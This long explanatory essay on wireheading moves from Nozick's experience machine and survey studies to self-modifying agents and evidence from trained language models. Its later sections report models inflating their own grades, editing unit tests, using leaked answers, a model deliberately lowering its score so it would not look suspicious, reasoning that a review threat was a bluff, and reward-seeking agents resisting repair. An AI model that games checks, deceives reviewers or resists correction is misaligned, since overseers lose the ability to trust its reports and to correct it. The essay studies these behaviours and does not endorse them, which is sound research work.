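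The player who wants her simulated city to thrive has a goal inside the simulation. She succeeds if she builds housing and transport that work under the game's rules. If she edits the population figure instead, she has wireheaded herself by the same standard as the controller that wedged its float. Unplugging her from the game would cut her off from the city she cares about.

The player has no need to forget that the city is simulated, but Nozick's later customer does forget. This difference suggests a test for unclear cases, which is whether the person would still enter if he had to remember where he was. If remembering would ruin the plan, his satisfaction must depend on a false belief, and his goal probably lies outside the simulation. The test isn't conclusive, since a hedonist might also prefer to forget because she expects to enjoy herself more that way.

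No one is obliged to have either kind of goal. A man who has spent his life helping others may now want only pleasant experiences for himself, and the tank would give him those. Another man may want to know what happened in ancient Rome. He would turn down a button that made him believe a more entertaining false history because it would keep him from knowing what happened, not because he expects to enjoy the truth more.

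### What people choose in surveys

Much depends on whether people want the thing or the experience of it, but the earliest arguments relied on philosophers' guesses. In 2012 Dan Weijers surveyed four classes of first-year students, two in marketing and two in philosophy, giving each student one of seven scenarios. *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers, 2013) reports that 66 of the 79 students who read Nozick's original scenario, or 84 per cent, preferred reality.

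Their written reasons were less convincing. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, 34 per cent of those who refused would not accept part of the story. Some, for example, worried that the machine would break down. Another 9 per cent thought that coming out every two years would be depressing. Weijers attributed a further 10 per cent of refusals to overactive imagination because these people found the machine scary or unnatural. *The Experience Machine* fairly objects that the machine's artificiality is one of Nozick's own reasons for refusing it.

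Felipe De Brigard had already reversed the question in a 2010 study. He asked students to imagine being told that their whole life so far had been a simulation, and to choose whether to be unplugged. Each version of the scenario went to 24 students. Of those told that their real life was in a maximum-security prison, 87 per cent chose to stay in the simulation, as did half of those told that their real life was that of a millionaire in Monaco.

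De Brigard's explanation was status quo bias, an unreasonable preference for leaving things as they are. On this account, people want to stay where they believe or imagine they already live, whether that is reality or a machine. The prison result adds little support, because anyone might prefer a pleasant illusion to a cell. The encyclopedia's statement that only 13 per cent chose reality when they imagined already being connected is misleading because it doesn't mention the prison.

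The Monaco case is more telling because a student who left would gain contact with reality and, very likely, a more comfortable life. Someone who cared only about pleasure and reality would have left, but half of the group chose to stay. Basil Smith argued in 2011 that they may have been thinking of the friends and family they would lose by leaving, and his own experiments suggested that this loss makes the bias look larger than it is. He also criticised De Brigard for using small groups and giving little information about the procedure.

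Weijers tried to remove any advantage an option gets from being familiar. In his scenario, a stranger called Boris has spent half his life in reality and half in a machine, without noticing the switches. Nearly all his best experiences happened in the machine. Boris must now choose reality or the machine for good, and he will forget having chosen. This time, 54.5 per cent of respondents said the machine would be best for him.

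That is about 40 percentage points more than accepted Nozick's original offer, but a preference for the familiar, or status quo bias, explains only part of the increase. Weijers changed the scenario in steps. Removing distracting features of the story added about 16 points, asking about a stranger instead of oneself added 12, and dividing the stranger's past evenly between the machine and reality added another 12. Choosing for a stranger may also weaken the preference for one's present life, so status quo bias could account for 12 to 24 of the 40 points.

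Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, noticed that Weijers had made Boris's life in the machine much more enjoyable than his real one. Respondents might value reality and still advise Boris to give it up for so much pleasure. Rowland rewrote the story so that both lives were equally happy and put it to 81 people recruited online. Seventy-three of them, just over 90 per cent, chose real life for Boris. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven gave explanations showing that they had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

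A simple calculation shows how these results can fit together. Suppose a person scores a life by

*w* × pleasure + (1 − *w*) × contact with reality,

where both quantities run from 0 to 1 and *w* is the weight given to pleasure. A perfect machine offers pleasure of 1 and contact of 0, so it scores *w*. An ordinary life with pleasure of 0.5 and contact of 1 scores 1 − 0.5*w*. The machine wins if *w* is above 2/3. Against a prison life with pleasure of only 0.1, it wins once *w* is above about 0.53. If the two lives are equally pleasant, reality wins for anybody who gives it any weight at all.

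Someone with a *w* of 0.7 would therefore plug in and lose something he values. He still wouldn't be wireheaded, because he would have chosen the better life by his full standard, which already counts the loss of reality. So giving up reality isn't enough to show that a person missed his goal.

Rowland's survey had no option for people who thought the two lives were equally good. The encyclopedia calls this a mistake that severely undermines the study. That seems too harsh, since Rowland asked for explanations, and only one of the 73 who chose reality said it made no difference. A better objection is that choosing reality requires no sacrifice in this story. Even someone who is almost sure that only pleasure matters might choose reality in case he is wrong. The result suggests that most people give reality some weight, but it doesn't show how much.

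In a 2018 study by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven, 29 per cent of participants accepted a short version of Nozick's machine, while 53 per cent accepted an "experience pill" that offered pleasure without the tank. The encyclopedia treats the pill as a different thought experiment, because someone who takes it still perceives the world correctly and loses only feelings that suit the situation. The pill resembles the rat's electrode, which raises the reward but leaves the links to the senses and to action intact. More people may have accepted the pill because they care more about keeping in touch with the world than about earning their pleasure, or just because they are used to taking pills.

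In *The experience machine and the expertise defense* (2018), Guido Löhr found little sign that philosophers follow the rules of the thought experiment better than other people do. Among those who preferred reality, 46 per cent of philosophers and 39 per cent of other people rejected or embellished part of the story. Philosophers were only slightly more consistent across versions of the story.

All this weakens Nozick's argument more than the case for calling the tank wireheading. His argument depends on the refusals showing that reality is valuable in itself, but a preference for the familiar could also explain them. Stevenson (2018), in *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being*, describes how hedonists use the new scenarios to deny that most people share Nozick's intuition. To judge whether a particular person is wireheading, we need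 to know only what she values, whether or not most people agree with her.

Even a preference for the familiar can be a goal that the tank would fail to meet. A woman who refuses to plug in because she dislikes any change might drop her objection on reflection. But if she refuses because she loves her husband and friends, a simulation that replaced them wouldn't give her what she wants, even if she cared nothing for reality in general. She might refuse to leave De Brigard's machine for the same reason. His story doesn't specify whether anyone else in the simulated life is conscious, so the husband she stays for might not be.

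## Which agents would rewrite their own goals?

A man who can't write a great novel could enter Nozick's tank and come to believe that he has written one. He could also take a pill that made him stop caring about novels, which would satisfy him while leaving his senses and beliefs accurate. An agent that can edit its own code could similarly replace its utility function with one that is easier to satisfy. The usual argument is that a capable planner would refuse, because it has to judge the change before making it, when it has only its present goals to judge by.

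### The chess machine

Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, describes a chess-playing robot that records its wins in an internal register. Suppose, for illustration, that the robot will win 1,000 games if it keeps playing. It could instead write a billion into the register and spend its time protecting that number, never winning a game. It could also rewrite its utility function so that every outcome scores the maximum, which would leave it no reason to play.

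| Act | Games won | Number in the register |
|---|---|---|
| Play on | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Overwrite the register | 0 | 1,000,000,000 |
| Rewrite the utility function | 0 | 0 |

A machine that values wins scores each act by the middle column. It can predict that overwriting the register would make it show a billion, but it also predicts that this would win no games, so it keeps playing. A machine that values the number in the register scores each act by the last column, so it overwrites the register.

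Neither machine rewrites its utility function, because its present function doesn't count the perfect satisfaction it would have after the rewrite. The machine that values the register therefore wireheads with its original goal intact.

Daniel Dewey makes the same argument about agents that compute utility from their history of actions and observations. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, he says such an agent uses its current utility function to choose actions, and replacing that function is unlikely to score well under it. The agent has no reason to falsify its memories either. If it tampered with its sensors, its history would contain evidence of the tampering, and a properly designed utility function would give the readings less weight.

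The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber built the principle into his Gödel machine, a design for a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, including its utility function. Before each rewrite, the program must prove that the new code will do strictly better according to its current utility function. A Gödel machine whose utility function counted chess wins could not prove this about a new function that would make it stop playing.

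Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, imagines someone offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses because he doesn't want anyone killed and knows that wanting to kill would make him more likely to do it. The pill might leave him a contented murderer, but that wouldn't help the people he killed. Yudkowsky concludes that "under ordinary circumstances" rational agents will change themselves only in ways that preserve their preferences about final outcomes. He calls this a folk theorem, a result that people in a field generally accept without a standard published proof.

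### Scoring the future by present or future goals

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) shows that only some agents are designed to judge outcomes by their present goals. Its example is a program that plays chess through a text interface. At each step the program receives a reward between 0 and 1, and its utility function returns that reward. A bug in the interface lets the program submit a command that replaces this function with one that always returns 1. Whether it uses the command depends on how it adds up future utility.

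- A *hedonistic* agent scores each future step by the utility function it will have at that step.
- An *ignorant* agent scores the future by its present function, but assumes that it will go on choosing actions as it does now, whatever changes it makes to itself.
- A *realistic* agent also uses its present function, but takes into account that the changed agent will choose the later actions.

Suppose each step counts for 0.9 times as much as the step before. A steady utility of *c* is then worth

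*c* + 0.9*c* + 0.81*c* + … = *c* / (1 − 0.9) = 10*c*.

The program averages 0.5 a step if it plays properly. It can submit the command along with an ordinary move, so it still gets 0.5 for the current step. After that it would have no reason to play well and would average only 0.1 by its original function.

| Agent | Value of playing on | Value of using the command |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5.0 | 10.0 |
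| Ignorant | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Realistic | 5.0 | 0.5 + 0.9 × 1.0 = 1.4 |

The hedonistic agent uses the command. The ignorant agent is indifferent, so it might use the command by accident and ruin its play. Only the realistic agent has a reason to refuse. Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent that starts out choosing optimally will make only changes that keep its actual behaviour optimal by its original utility function. It can still make its code faster, for example. Designers therefore don't have to penalise self-modification, and such a penalty might block useful changes along with harmful ones.

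Hibbard had already proved a weaker result, for an agent that changes itself only if the change is a strict improvement. A strictly better replacement would have to choose a better action at some later step, but the original agent already chooses the best action at every step, so it never changes itself. Hibbard also assumes that nothing in the environment can read or alter the agent's program. Everitt and colleagues point out that his result holds even for ignorant agents, which see no difference between changing themselves and staying the same. Under Hibbard's rule, such agents stay the same. The rule may be sensible, but it means that his proof doesn't depend on the agent understanding what the change would do.

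Some agents are also supposed to change their goals as they learn. A LessWrong post, *Value learners and wireheading*, describes a drone that has to deliver a sandwich but doesn't know whether its owner is at home or at work. It gives equal weight to two utility functions, one that values delivery to the home and one that values delivery to the workplace. It can find out where the owner is at a small loss of utility, say 0.05. Under its current mix of goals, delivery to either place is worth 0.5, so finding out first lowers the score to 0.45. If the drone instead uses the function it will have after finding out, it expects 1 − 0.05 = 0.95. The drone therefore has to judge by its future goals to make the sensible choice, which is to find out first.

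This is a real exception, but a designer can avoid it in the drone's case. If the drone's only goal is to bring the sandwich to its owner, the owner's location is a fact to discover, and the drone can value learning it without changing its goals. The problem is harder to remove when the designers don't know what the agent should value. They need a way to let evidence change the agent's goals without letting the agent choose the evidence that suits it. Everitt and Hutter's restriction on the chess program that wanted to lose was one attempt to do this.

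Even when an agent judges by its present goals, the argument holds only if those goals are about the world, the agent foresees what a change would do, and it acts as one whole.

### Is the goal about the world?

The machine that values its register fails this condition, although it calculates as carefully as the machine that values wins. Omohundro's remedy is to define the utility function in terms of what the designer wants to happen in the world. This is difficult, and model-based utility functions are one attempt to do it.

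Even an agent with a suitable goal might sometimes change it. Omohundro gives three cases, all of which arise because a utility function is a physical thing stored somewhere in the world:

- The function might refer to itself. An agent that values the time during which its stored utility function equals zero should set the function to zero. Omohundro thinks that few people would want to build such an agent.
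- The function might take up a lot of memory, so that the agent gains by deleting parts it never expects to use.
- The agent might want to deter an enemy. It could add a desire for revenge to its utility function and then show the enemy what it had done. Omohundro credits this case to Carl Shulman.

Suppose a rival is about to take half of the chess machine's computing power, which would cut its wins from 1,000 to 500. The machine can try to deter the rival by giving itself a desire for revenge, though retaliating would lose it another 200 wins. If the rival sees the change and backs down nine times out of ten, the machine expects 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 300 = 930 wins. It should therefore make the change, even though it will sometimes sacrifice wins for revenge. The example contradicts the simple claim that agents never alter their goals, but it fits the argument behind that claim, because the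 change serves the machine's present goal. The change isn't wireheading, because the machine expects to win more games.

Yampolskiy suggests that an agent that fully understands its own design might realise that, whatever its particular goal, its "meta-goal" is to fulfil goals in general. It could then switch to goals that are easier to fulfil. But a chess machine can know that it is a device for pursuing goals without valuing goal fulfilment as such. Similarly, a doctor who learns that she evolved to spread her genes doesn't have to start wanting more children. An agent would have this reason to switch only if it was built to value fulfilling goals, whatever they are, as the hedonistic agent is.

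### Does the agent foresee the effect?

Tomasik (2014) argues that wireheading may be uncommon because agents tend to be either too simple to know how to do it or clever enough to see that they shouldn't. An animal fleeing a predator can't make itself believe it is relaxing on a beach, because its control centres have no direct access to its beliefs. An AI with a good model of the world might have such access, but it would predict that false beliefs would stop it from achieving its current goals. Tomasik calls the argument speculative and says he has heard of AIs that did wirehead themselves. One example is Eurisko, a program that rewrote its own rules overnight.

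An agent could fall between the two groups, which weakens this argument. Finding a way to rewrite a utility function takes less understanding than predicting how the rewritten agent will behave. The ignorant agent, for example, can play chess very well and know the command without realising that the command will change how it plays. Tomasik himself allows for accidents. A simple light-seeking robot might press itself against a bulb forever, and a more sophisticated agent might fail to notice that an upgrade would corrupt its goals.

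Yampolskiy thinks that even a very intelligent agent would have such accidents. Gandhi knows exactly what his pill does, but an agent that finds a pill in real life has to analyse it, and a perfect analysis is next to impossible. Suppose the agent correctly judges 99 per cent of the changes it considers making to its utility function. If its errors are independent, the chance that it makes none in *n* judgments is 0.99ⁿ. This is about 90 per cent after 10 changes and

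0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.366,

or about 37 per cent, after 100. After 500 it is below 1 per cent.

Yampolskiy goes further and expects a superintelligent machine to go astray as soon as someone turns it on, since it would make trillions of decisions per second. But hardly any of those decisions would be about changing its goals. A chess machine can choose a million moves without changing its utility function. The 99 per cent figure applies only to proposed changes, and an agent can decline to consider most of them, as Gandhi can leave an unlabelled pill alone. The figure also counts two kinds of mistake together, though accepting a change that corrupts the goal could be disastrous and rejecting a harmless improvement only loses the improvement.

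The judgments may not be independent, which could be better or worse for the agent. If all 100 depend on a single theory of how the agent's code works, and that theory has a 99 per cent chance of being right, the chance of no error stays at 99 per cent. But if the theory is wrong, the agent may get many changes wrong at once, and checking them again with the same theory won't help.

The agent may also get better at judging changes as it improves. If the error rate starts at 1 per cent and halves after every ten changes, the chance of never making an error remains about 82 per cent, however many changes follow. But an early mistake could make its later judgments worse, because once a bad change has altered the utility function, the agent judges the next change by the altered function. It then has no reason to restore the old one, and may resist anyone who tries.

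An agent can even lose its goal without misjudging anything. Suppose each upgrade would let the chess machine win 5 per cent more games, but carries a known 1 per cent risk of corrupting its utility function, after which it would win none. One upgrade multiplies the expected number of wins by 0.99 × 1.05 = 1.0395, so the machine should accept it. Accepting 100 such upgrades multiplies expected wins by about 48, but the chance that the machine still has its original goal falls to 37 per cent. Judging upgrades by its present goal therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent will keep that goal, because a machine that only maximises expected wins will risk its goal whenever the gain is large enough.

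Real upgrades probably wouldn't compound so neatly, and a designer could make the agent more cautious. But the agent would still have to treat losing its goal as worse than losing the wins, and nothing in the argument requires it to.

### Does the agent act as one whole?

In *Superintelligence and wireheading*, Armstrong divides an imaginary AI into five parts, one each for interpreting evidence, suggesting plans, predicting their results, rating those results and making the final decision. Armstrong asks what would happen if only some of these parts improved, whereas people usually imagine that a more intelligent AI is better at everything.

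A part of an AI might stop working properly as it became more powerful. A predictor with a rough model of human beings could search so many possibilities that it found matches for the model everywhere, and start predicting that rocks and waterfalls would answer questions. An AI with this fault would mostly be useless. If the part that rates plans broke down in a similar way while everything else worked well, the AI could competently carry out plans it had rated almost at random.

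The more serious possibility is that one part of the AI becomes good at the wrong task. The decision part is supposed to choose the plan with the highest rating, but it might learn to predict the ratings and start choosing plans that will lead to high ratings later. It might then rewire the rating part to always give high scores, and protect that change from repair. The AI would then have been wireheaded by one of its own parts, even though its overall utility function was about the world.

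The chess machine's rating part counts wins, so it gives 1,000 to playing on and 0 to a plan for rewiring itself. A decision part that compares these two ratings chooses to play. The machine goes wrong only if its decision part tries to maximise all the ratings it will ever receive, because it then chooses the rewiring, after which it can expect a billion. The captured AI contains a hedonistic agent of this kind, although its designers intended a realistic one.

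A commenter on the post asks why anyone would train the decision part to care about future ratings instead of the quality of the present decision. The commenter also asks why the predictor would want more resources, as Armstrong suggests, when its only task is to predict well. These questions show that greater ability alone isn't enough to cause the problem. Designers who train the decision part on one choice at a time give it little reason to influence later ratings. If they train it on the total rating over a long series of choices, they reward it for influencing later ratings, which is the behaviour Armstrong fears.

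Gandhi's refusal depends on his acting on the values he would cite if asked. People who are divided, like the heroin user who wants to stop, don't meet this condition, so we can infer little from his refusal about someone who strongly craves the pill.

### Which agents the argument protects

The argument applies best to an agent that values something in the world, understands its own workings well enough to predict the effect of a change, and has no part that pursues a different goal. Such an agent doesn't need a lock on its utility function, although it may still accept risks like the chess upgrades. Designers could also make an agent feel revulsion at editing its own code. But Omohundro expects an agent with a reason to make the change to build another program to do it, and Tyler suggests that it would hire a third party.

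Nobody has shown that a real system will meet these conditions. Tyler points out that there is little direct experimental evidence, and no rigorous proof that real systems will keep stable goals once they can modify themselves. He thinks the harder condition to meet is that the goal accurately represents what the designer wants. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* sets aside reward-maximising agents because they may hijack their own reward function, and adds that such an agent may never become superintelligent because it doesn't model itself. That may be true of simple learning programs, but a reward-seeking agent can have a model of itself, and a good one would help it find the register.

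A reward-seeking agent that judges changes by its present goal will still take over the source of its reward, even if it is realistic, foresees every effect and acts as one whole. Everitt and colleagues say in a footnote that their result doesn't stop their chess program from altering the chessboard software to give it high rewards for losing positions. The program would refuse to replace its utility function with one that always returned 1, but it would then arrange to receive a reward of 1 at every step, because reward is its present goal.

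By the same argument, such an agent will also resist repair. Suppose engineers offer the machine that values its register an update that would make it value wins. It would then play chess and the register would reach 1,000, whereas without the update it can write a billion there. The update is much worse by its present goal, so the machine refuses it for the same reason Gandhi refuses the pill. The engineers would have to install the update before the machine could stop them.

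## Recognising wireheading in systems that have been built

The designer of a tank controller can look up whether it scores the readings or the water itself. This isn't possible with a language model, because nobody wrote down what it should score. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the model's outputs do well, and people then have to infer from its behaviour what goal, if any, it has.

### What to look for

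Suppose the farmer buys a controller second-hand and can't read its code. Its log shows a full tank every day at noon, but his cattle keep running out of water. Measured success has risen without the intended result, which is the usual reason for suspecting wireheading. But the float may have jammed, or the controller may be filling the tank just before noon and letting it drain afterwards. The second case is ordinary reward hacking, because every reading is true.

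The farmer therefore needs to check whether the controller acts on the measuring process. If he sees its arm holding up the float, he can rule out both of those explanations, although the arm might have been clearing weed. The best evidence comes from separating the signal from the task, as in the test of moving the barometers. If he moves the float into a bucket, a controller that pursues readings will fill the bucket, while one that pursues water in the tank will keep filling the tank, provided it understands that he has moved the float.

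A gap between the score and the result proves little without the other evidence. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) put four language models into small grid games with two scores, an observed reward and a hidden one that measures what the designers want. In one game the agent is supposed to water tomatoes, but one square makes every tomato look watered. GPT-5-mini averaged 13.26 in observed reward and only 3.41 in hidden reward, which is consistent with exploiting what it observed. But the prompts listed the available actions and not the aim, so the model might have used the square without understanding it.

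In a boat-race game, GPT-5-mini stepped back and forth between two squares to collect the same reward repeatedly. Its hidden reward was 12.66 and its observed reward was 9.43, so checking only for an observed reward above the hidden one would have missed the exploit. Qwen3-235B-Instruct's hidden reward on the same game rose from −9.06 to 21.96 when the prompt told it to complete laps, so it had failed partly because it didn't know the task.

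Good scores can mislead too. Qwen3-235B-Thinking did very well in a game that tests whether an agent resists being switched off, but its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the off switch for an item to collect.

Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models directly on the observed reward, and the gap between the two scores widened. The models were competent enough to find a rewarding routine early, and they settled into it before discovering the safe one. A model can do this without having the reward itself as a goal.

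### Two early demonstrations

*AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) presents small working versions of AIXI and related agents that run in a web browser. In the wireheading demonstration, an agent searched a grid for a tile that dispensed reward. It could plan six steps ahead, and as soon as a blue "self-modification" tile came within that range, it gave up the search and went straight there. From then on, everything it observed carried the maximum reward, and it did nothing useful because no action was better than any other. This is clear wireheading, but the agent's designer had built in both the goal of maximising reward and the means of falsifying the reward.

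In *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir (2018) trained agents to play Snake, a video game in which a snake grows as it eats and dies if it hits a wall or itself. They added a "drug" fruit that gave a larger immediate reward than an ordinary seed but made the snake grow faster, which made it harder to steer. The agents used Q-learning, which estimates the long-term reward of each action by trial and error. A seed gave a reward of 20 and added one unit of length. The drug gave 30 and added four units in one experiment, and gave 120 and added eight in another. Agents trained with these drugs ate slightly more drugs than seeds and scored lower overall than agents whose drug had no effect.

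This was probably not wireheading. The reward for the drug was part of the score, and the agents' total score went down. The difference between the numbers of drugs and seeds eaten was also not significant, and the agents may just have got stuck in a mediocre strategy.

The theory behind the experiment has a problem as well. Behzadan and colleagues derived a condition that should guarantee addiction,

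(*k* − 1)/*γ* > *n*² − *L*₀,

where *k* is the drug's reward divided by the seed's, *γ* is the weight on the next step's reward, *n* is the width of the grid and *L*₀ is the snake's starting length. They say that *k* = 6 satisfies it. With their values of *γ* = 0.9, *n* = 8 and *L*₀ = 4, however, the left side is about 5.6 and the right side is 60. The drug would have to pay more than 55 times as much as a seed.

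### Letting a model mark its own work

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* tested what happens when a language model's own grades become its reward. This matters in practice because developers increasingly have models criticise and score their own outputs. The researchers used two fairly small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks:

- deciding whether a film review was positive or negative
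- single-digit arithmetic
- summarising a news article in one sentence, which a program scored by its overlap with a reference summary.

The models were trained under three conditions. In Control, the reward was the external score for the answer. In Honest, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade had no effect on the reward. In Selfgrade, the grade was the reward. Honest and Selfgrade used the same prompts, so any difference between them comes from the link between grade and reward. Each run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples.

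The paper first proves that an ideal reward-seeking agent in the Selfgrade position should always inflate its grade. Suppose it can award itself 1 at every step, while honest work earns at most *r*, which is below 1. If each step counts *γ* times as much as the one before, doing one step honestly and then inflating costs at least

1/(1 − *γ*) − [*r* + *γ*/(1 − *γ*)] = 1 − *r*.

With *γ* = 0.9 and *r* = 0.2, constant inflation is worth 10 to the agent, and even one honest step lowers the total to 9.2.

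The models behaved much as the proof predicts. When Llama summarised articles under Selfgrade, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its external score stayed around 0.05. Under Control, both were about 0.20. Under Selfgrade, grade inflation (the average self-given grade minus the average external score) was about 0.92 for summaries and about 0.20 for film reviews.

Decoupling the grade from the reward reduced inflation but didn't remove it on summaries, where it was still about 0.55 under Honest. On the other two tasks it was close to zero or negative. Tying the grade to the reward added roughly 0.37 to the inflation on summaries. The remaining 0.55 may exaggerate how overconfident the models were, because a good summary can score poorly if it uses different words from the reference, and a model that gave it a high grade would not be far wrong. This scoring problem affects both conditions,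 so it doesn't explain the difference between them.

The low quality of the Selfgrade summaries is not very surprising, because the reward in that condition never depended on the summary, so training didn't encourage the model to write a good one. On arithmetic, however, Mistral kept an accuracy of 0.75 while inflating its grades. A model can inflate its grades and still do the task, so checking accuracy alone is not a reliable way to detect the inflation.

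| Definition | Verdict on Selfgrade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Two utilities, judged by the designer's goal | Wireheaded, but did not wirehead itself | The grade rises without better work, but the researchers made the gap |
| Two utilities, judged by the function computed | Not wireheaded | The model gets the only reward on offer |
| Narrow channel | Wireheading | A single number meant to measure quality stops measuring it |
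| Gaming or tampering | Arguable | The scoring program is unchanged, but its only input is false |
| Parts within reach | Wireheading | The Control model can't set its own reward, and behaves differently |

All these verdicts assume that the model is an agent. The training method, called REINFORCE, makes an output more likely if it received more reward than the recent average. A model can learn to write high grades this way without predicting that a high grade will bring it reward. Someone who thinks an agent must make such predictions could accept every measurement in the paper and still conclude that no wireheading occurred.

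The researchers also gave the models the reward channel, so the experiment can't show whether a model would look for one. They warn that decoupling may not be enough for more capable models, which might inflate their grades to influence whether people deploy them.

### Edited tests and leaked answers

Larger models have interfered with their evaluations even when they weren't given a place to enter their own grade. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained to write code. The training rewarded any solution that passed its unit tests, short programs that check whether code works. Both models learned to change the test files.

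This is tampering. It is also wireheading by Armstrong's definition, because a test file is tiny compared with the software it checks, and a pass no longer means that the software works.

METR (2026), an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had obtained information about the hidden tests for one task and source code containing the expected answer for another. A score earned this way is weak evidence of ability, but the scorer itself works properly. This is therefore better classified as gaming, and Armstrong's definition would probably not count it as wireheading.

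The third case is harder to classify. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's system card (its published safety report) for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes an episode in which the model gained unauthorised access to the correct labels, then deliberately submitted an imperfect answer because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A judge who looked only for the highest possible score would have missed this episode. Using the labels was gaming, but giving up part of the score to mislead whoever might review the result resembles tampering with human feedback.

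These distinctions affect how people measure AI progress. METR estimates a model's 50 per cent time horizon, the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. METR detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol at a higher rate than for any public model it had tested with the same standard set-up, and the model's time horizon depends almost entirely on how cheating is counted.

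| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. Counting cheating as failure treats the model as unable to do tasks that it might have managed honestly. Counting it as success treats the model as able to solve a task just because it had the answer. Leaving it out removes several of the long tasks that give METR the most information. In all three rows, any cheating that METR failed to detect counts as success.

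Based on other benchmarks and the general trend, METR believed that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. It also cautioned that the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats.

METR was somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved so openly, because this suggests that OpenAI could also detect something worse. If later models showed far fewer signs of misbehaviour, METR might worry more, because those models could have learned to avoid detection. Finding no misbehaviour is therefore weak evidence that a capable model isn't interfering with its evaluation.

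### Turner's argument

It is tempting to conclude that these models want high scores, since people trained them on scores. In 2022 the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that this doesn't follow. His argument is about methods such as REINFORCE, in which each update to the network is roughly

Δ*θ* = *α*(*r* − *b*) ∇log *π*(*a* | *s*).

Here *θ* stands for the network's adjustable numbers, *π*(*a* | *s*) is the probability it gives to action *a* in situation *s*, *b* is the recent average reward and *α* is a small step size. The reward *r* appears only as a multiplier that determines how strongly the update favours or discourages the action just taken, regardless of what led the network to take it.

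Suppose a woman trains a robot to put rubbish in a bin by pressing a reward button each time it succeeds. While the robot works, it is recognising rubbish and steering towards the bin, so the updates strengthen those routines. If the robot later finds out what the button does, it could press the button itself, but training has never strengthened a routine aimed at button presses. A robot that can look ahead will also predict that pressing the button would train it to press more and tidy less, so it has the same reason to leave the button alone as Gandhi has to refuse the pill.

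Turner rejects the objection that training, by keeping whatever earns high reward, must eventually produce systems that seek reward. Turner argues that training equally favours everything that goes along with reward. If the robot earns reward exactly when rubbish lands in the bin, a robot whose goal is tidy rooms does as well in training as one whose goal is reward. Similarly, natural selection favoured the spread of genes but produced parents who love their children.

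Another objection relies on theorems showing that certain learning methods eventually find the policy that earns the most reward. Those theorems generally require the agent to keep trying every action. A person who learned this way would have to try every drug, and a robot would soon destroy itself.

Turner doesn't apply the argument to AIXI, which seeks reward by definition. The argument also doesn't rule out wireheading in the reward-seeking tank controller, because its designer wrote the readings into its scoring rule. Some of his critics say that "what the agent optimises" is ambiguous, because the learning method can optimise for reward while the trained system optimises for something else. *Two notions of a goal* adds that learning and choosing actions separate when training stops, since the system then only chooses actions. People never stop learning, so they do both together.

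A more serious reply is that a language model, unlike Turner's robot, may already have thoughts about reward that the early updates could strengthen, because it has read about reward, graders and misbehaving AIs before this kind of training begins. Turner now accepts that he overlooked this and considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022. He also suggests that models may pick up the stereotype that clever AIs always chase reward and then behave that way themselves.

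The variety of training tasks may matter just as much. A routine for handling rubbish helps only when there is rubbish, whereas working out what the grader wants can help on almost any task. Cohen made a similar point about an agent that keeps receiving new video games. Turner replies that varied training selects just as strongly for doing each task well. That is true, but a model has limited capacity, and it may learn one habit that helps across tasks more easily than thousands that each help with only one.

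Turner still distinguishes a model that exploits a flaw in its task from one that tries to increase the reward signal for its own sake. He calls a system a reward optimiser only if it reliably chooses getting the reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting the reward. He cites a 2024 Anthropic experiment in which researchers tried to lead a model step by step towards rewriting its own reward function. The model rewrote it in well under 1 per cent of trials. This is only weak evidence for his view, because a model that pursues reward might not think of getting it that way, or might expect to be caught.

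### Do trained models seek reward?

There is now plenty of evidence that models think about their graders. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a post by researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) report that such reasoning increased during part of the training of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, and of newer models. It increased in games and tests of ability as well as in tests of the models' conduct. This reasoning is not enough to show wireheading, because a model that thinks about its grader may still care about the task.

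*A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* separates the signal from the task. It instructs a model to output one kind of number, odd or even, and includes a hint that the grading rewards the other kind. A late checkpoint of o3 (a copy of the model saved late in training) followed the hint more often than an early one. It sometimes did so even when told in the prompt that this would go against what the developers wanted, or that people would read its reasoning. In some of those cases it decided that the threat of review was a bluff.

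The late checkpoint had not yet been through safety training, and the released version of o3 followed the hint less often. The instruction and the hint also contradicted each other, so the model may have been guessing which one its developers meant.

Højmark and colleagues tried to avoid this confusion by changing the model's beliefs instead of its prompt. They wrote thousands of fictitious documents, such as news articles and company memos, and trained two copies of a model on them. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards a certain style of code, *f*, and users or company leaders who prefer the opposite style, *g*. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The documents never showed an AI acting on the preferences, so the model had no examples to imitate.

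If *R* is the rate at which a copy uses style *f*, the measure of reward-seeking is

Δ = logit *R*(grader wants *f*, users want *g*) − logit *R*(grader wants *g*, users want *f*).

The logit of a rate *R* is the logarithm of *R*/(1 − *R*), and it makes changes near 0 or 100 per cent comparable with changes in the middle. A positive Δ means the model favours the grader's preference. The preferences must be opposed because, in earlier trials, a model that learned about one party's taste also attributed it to the others.

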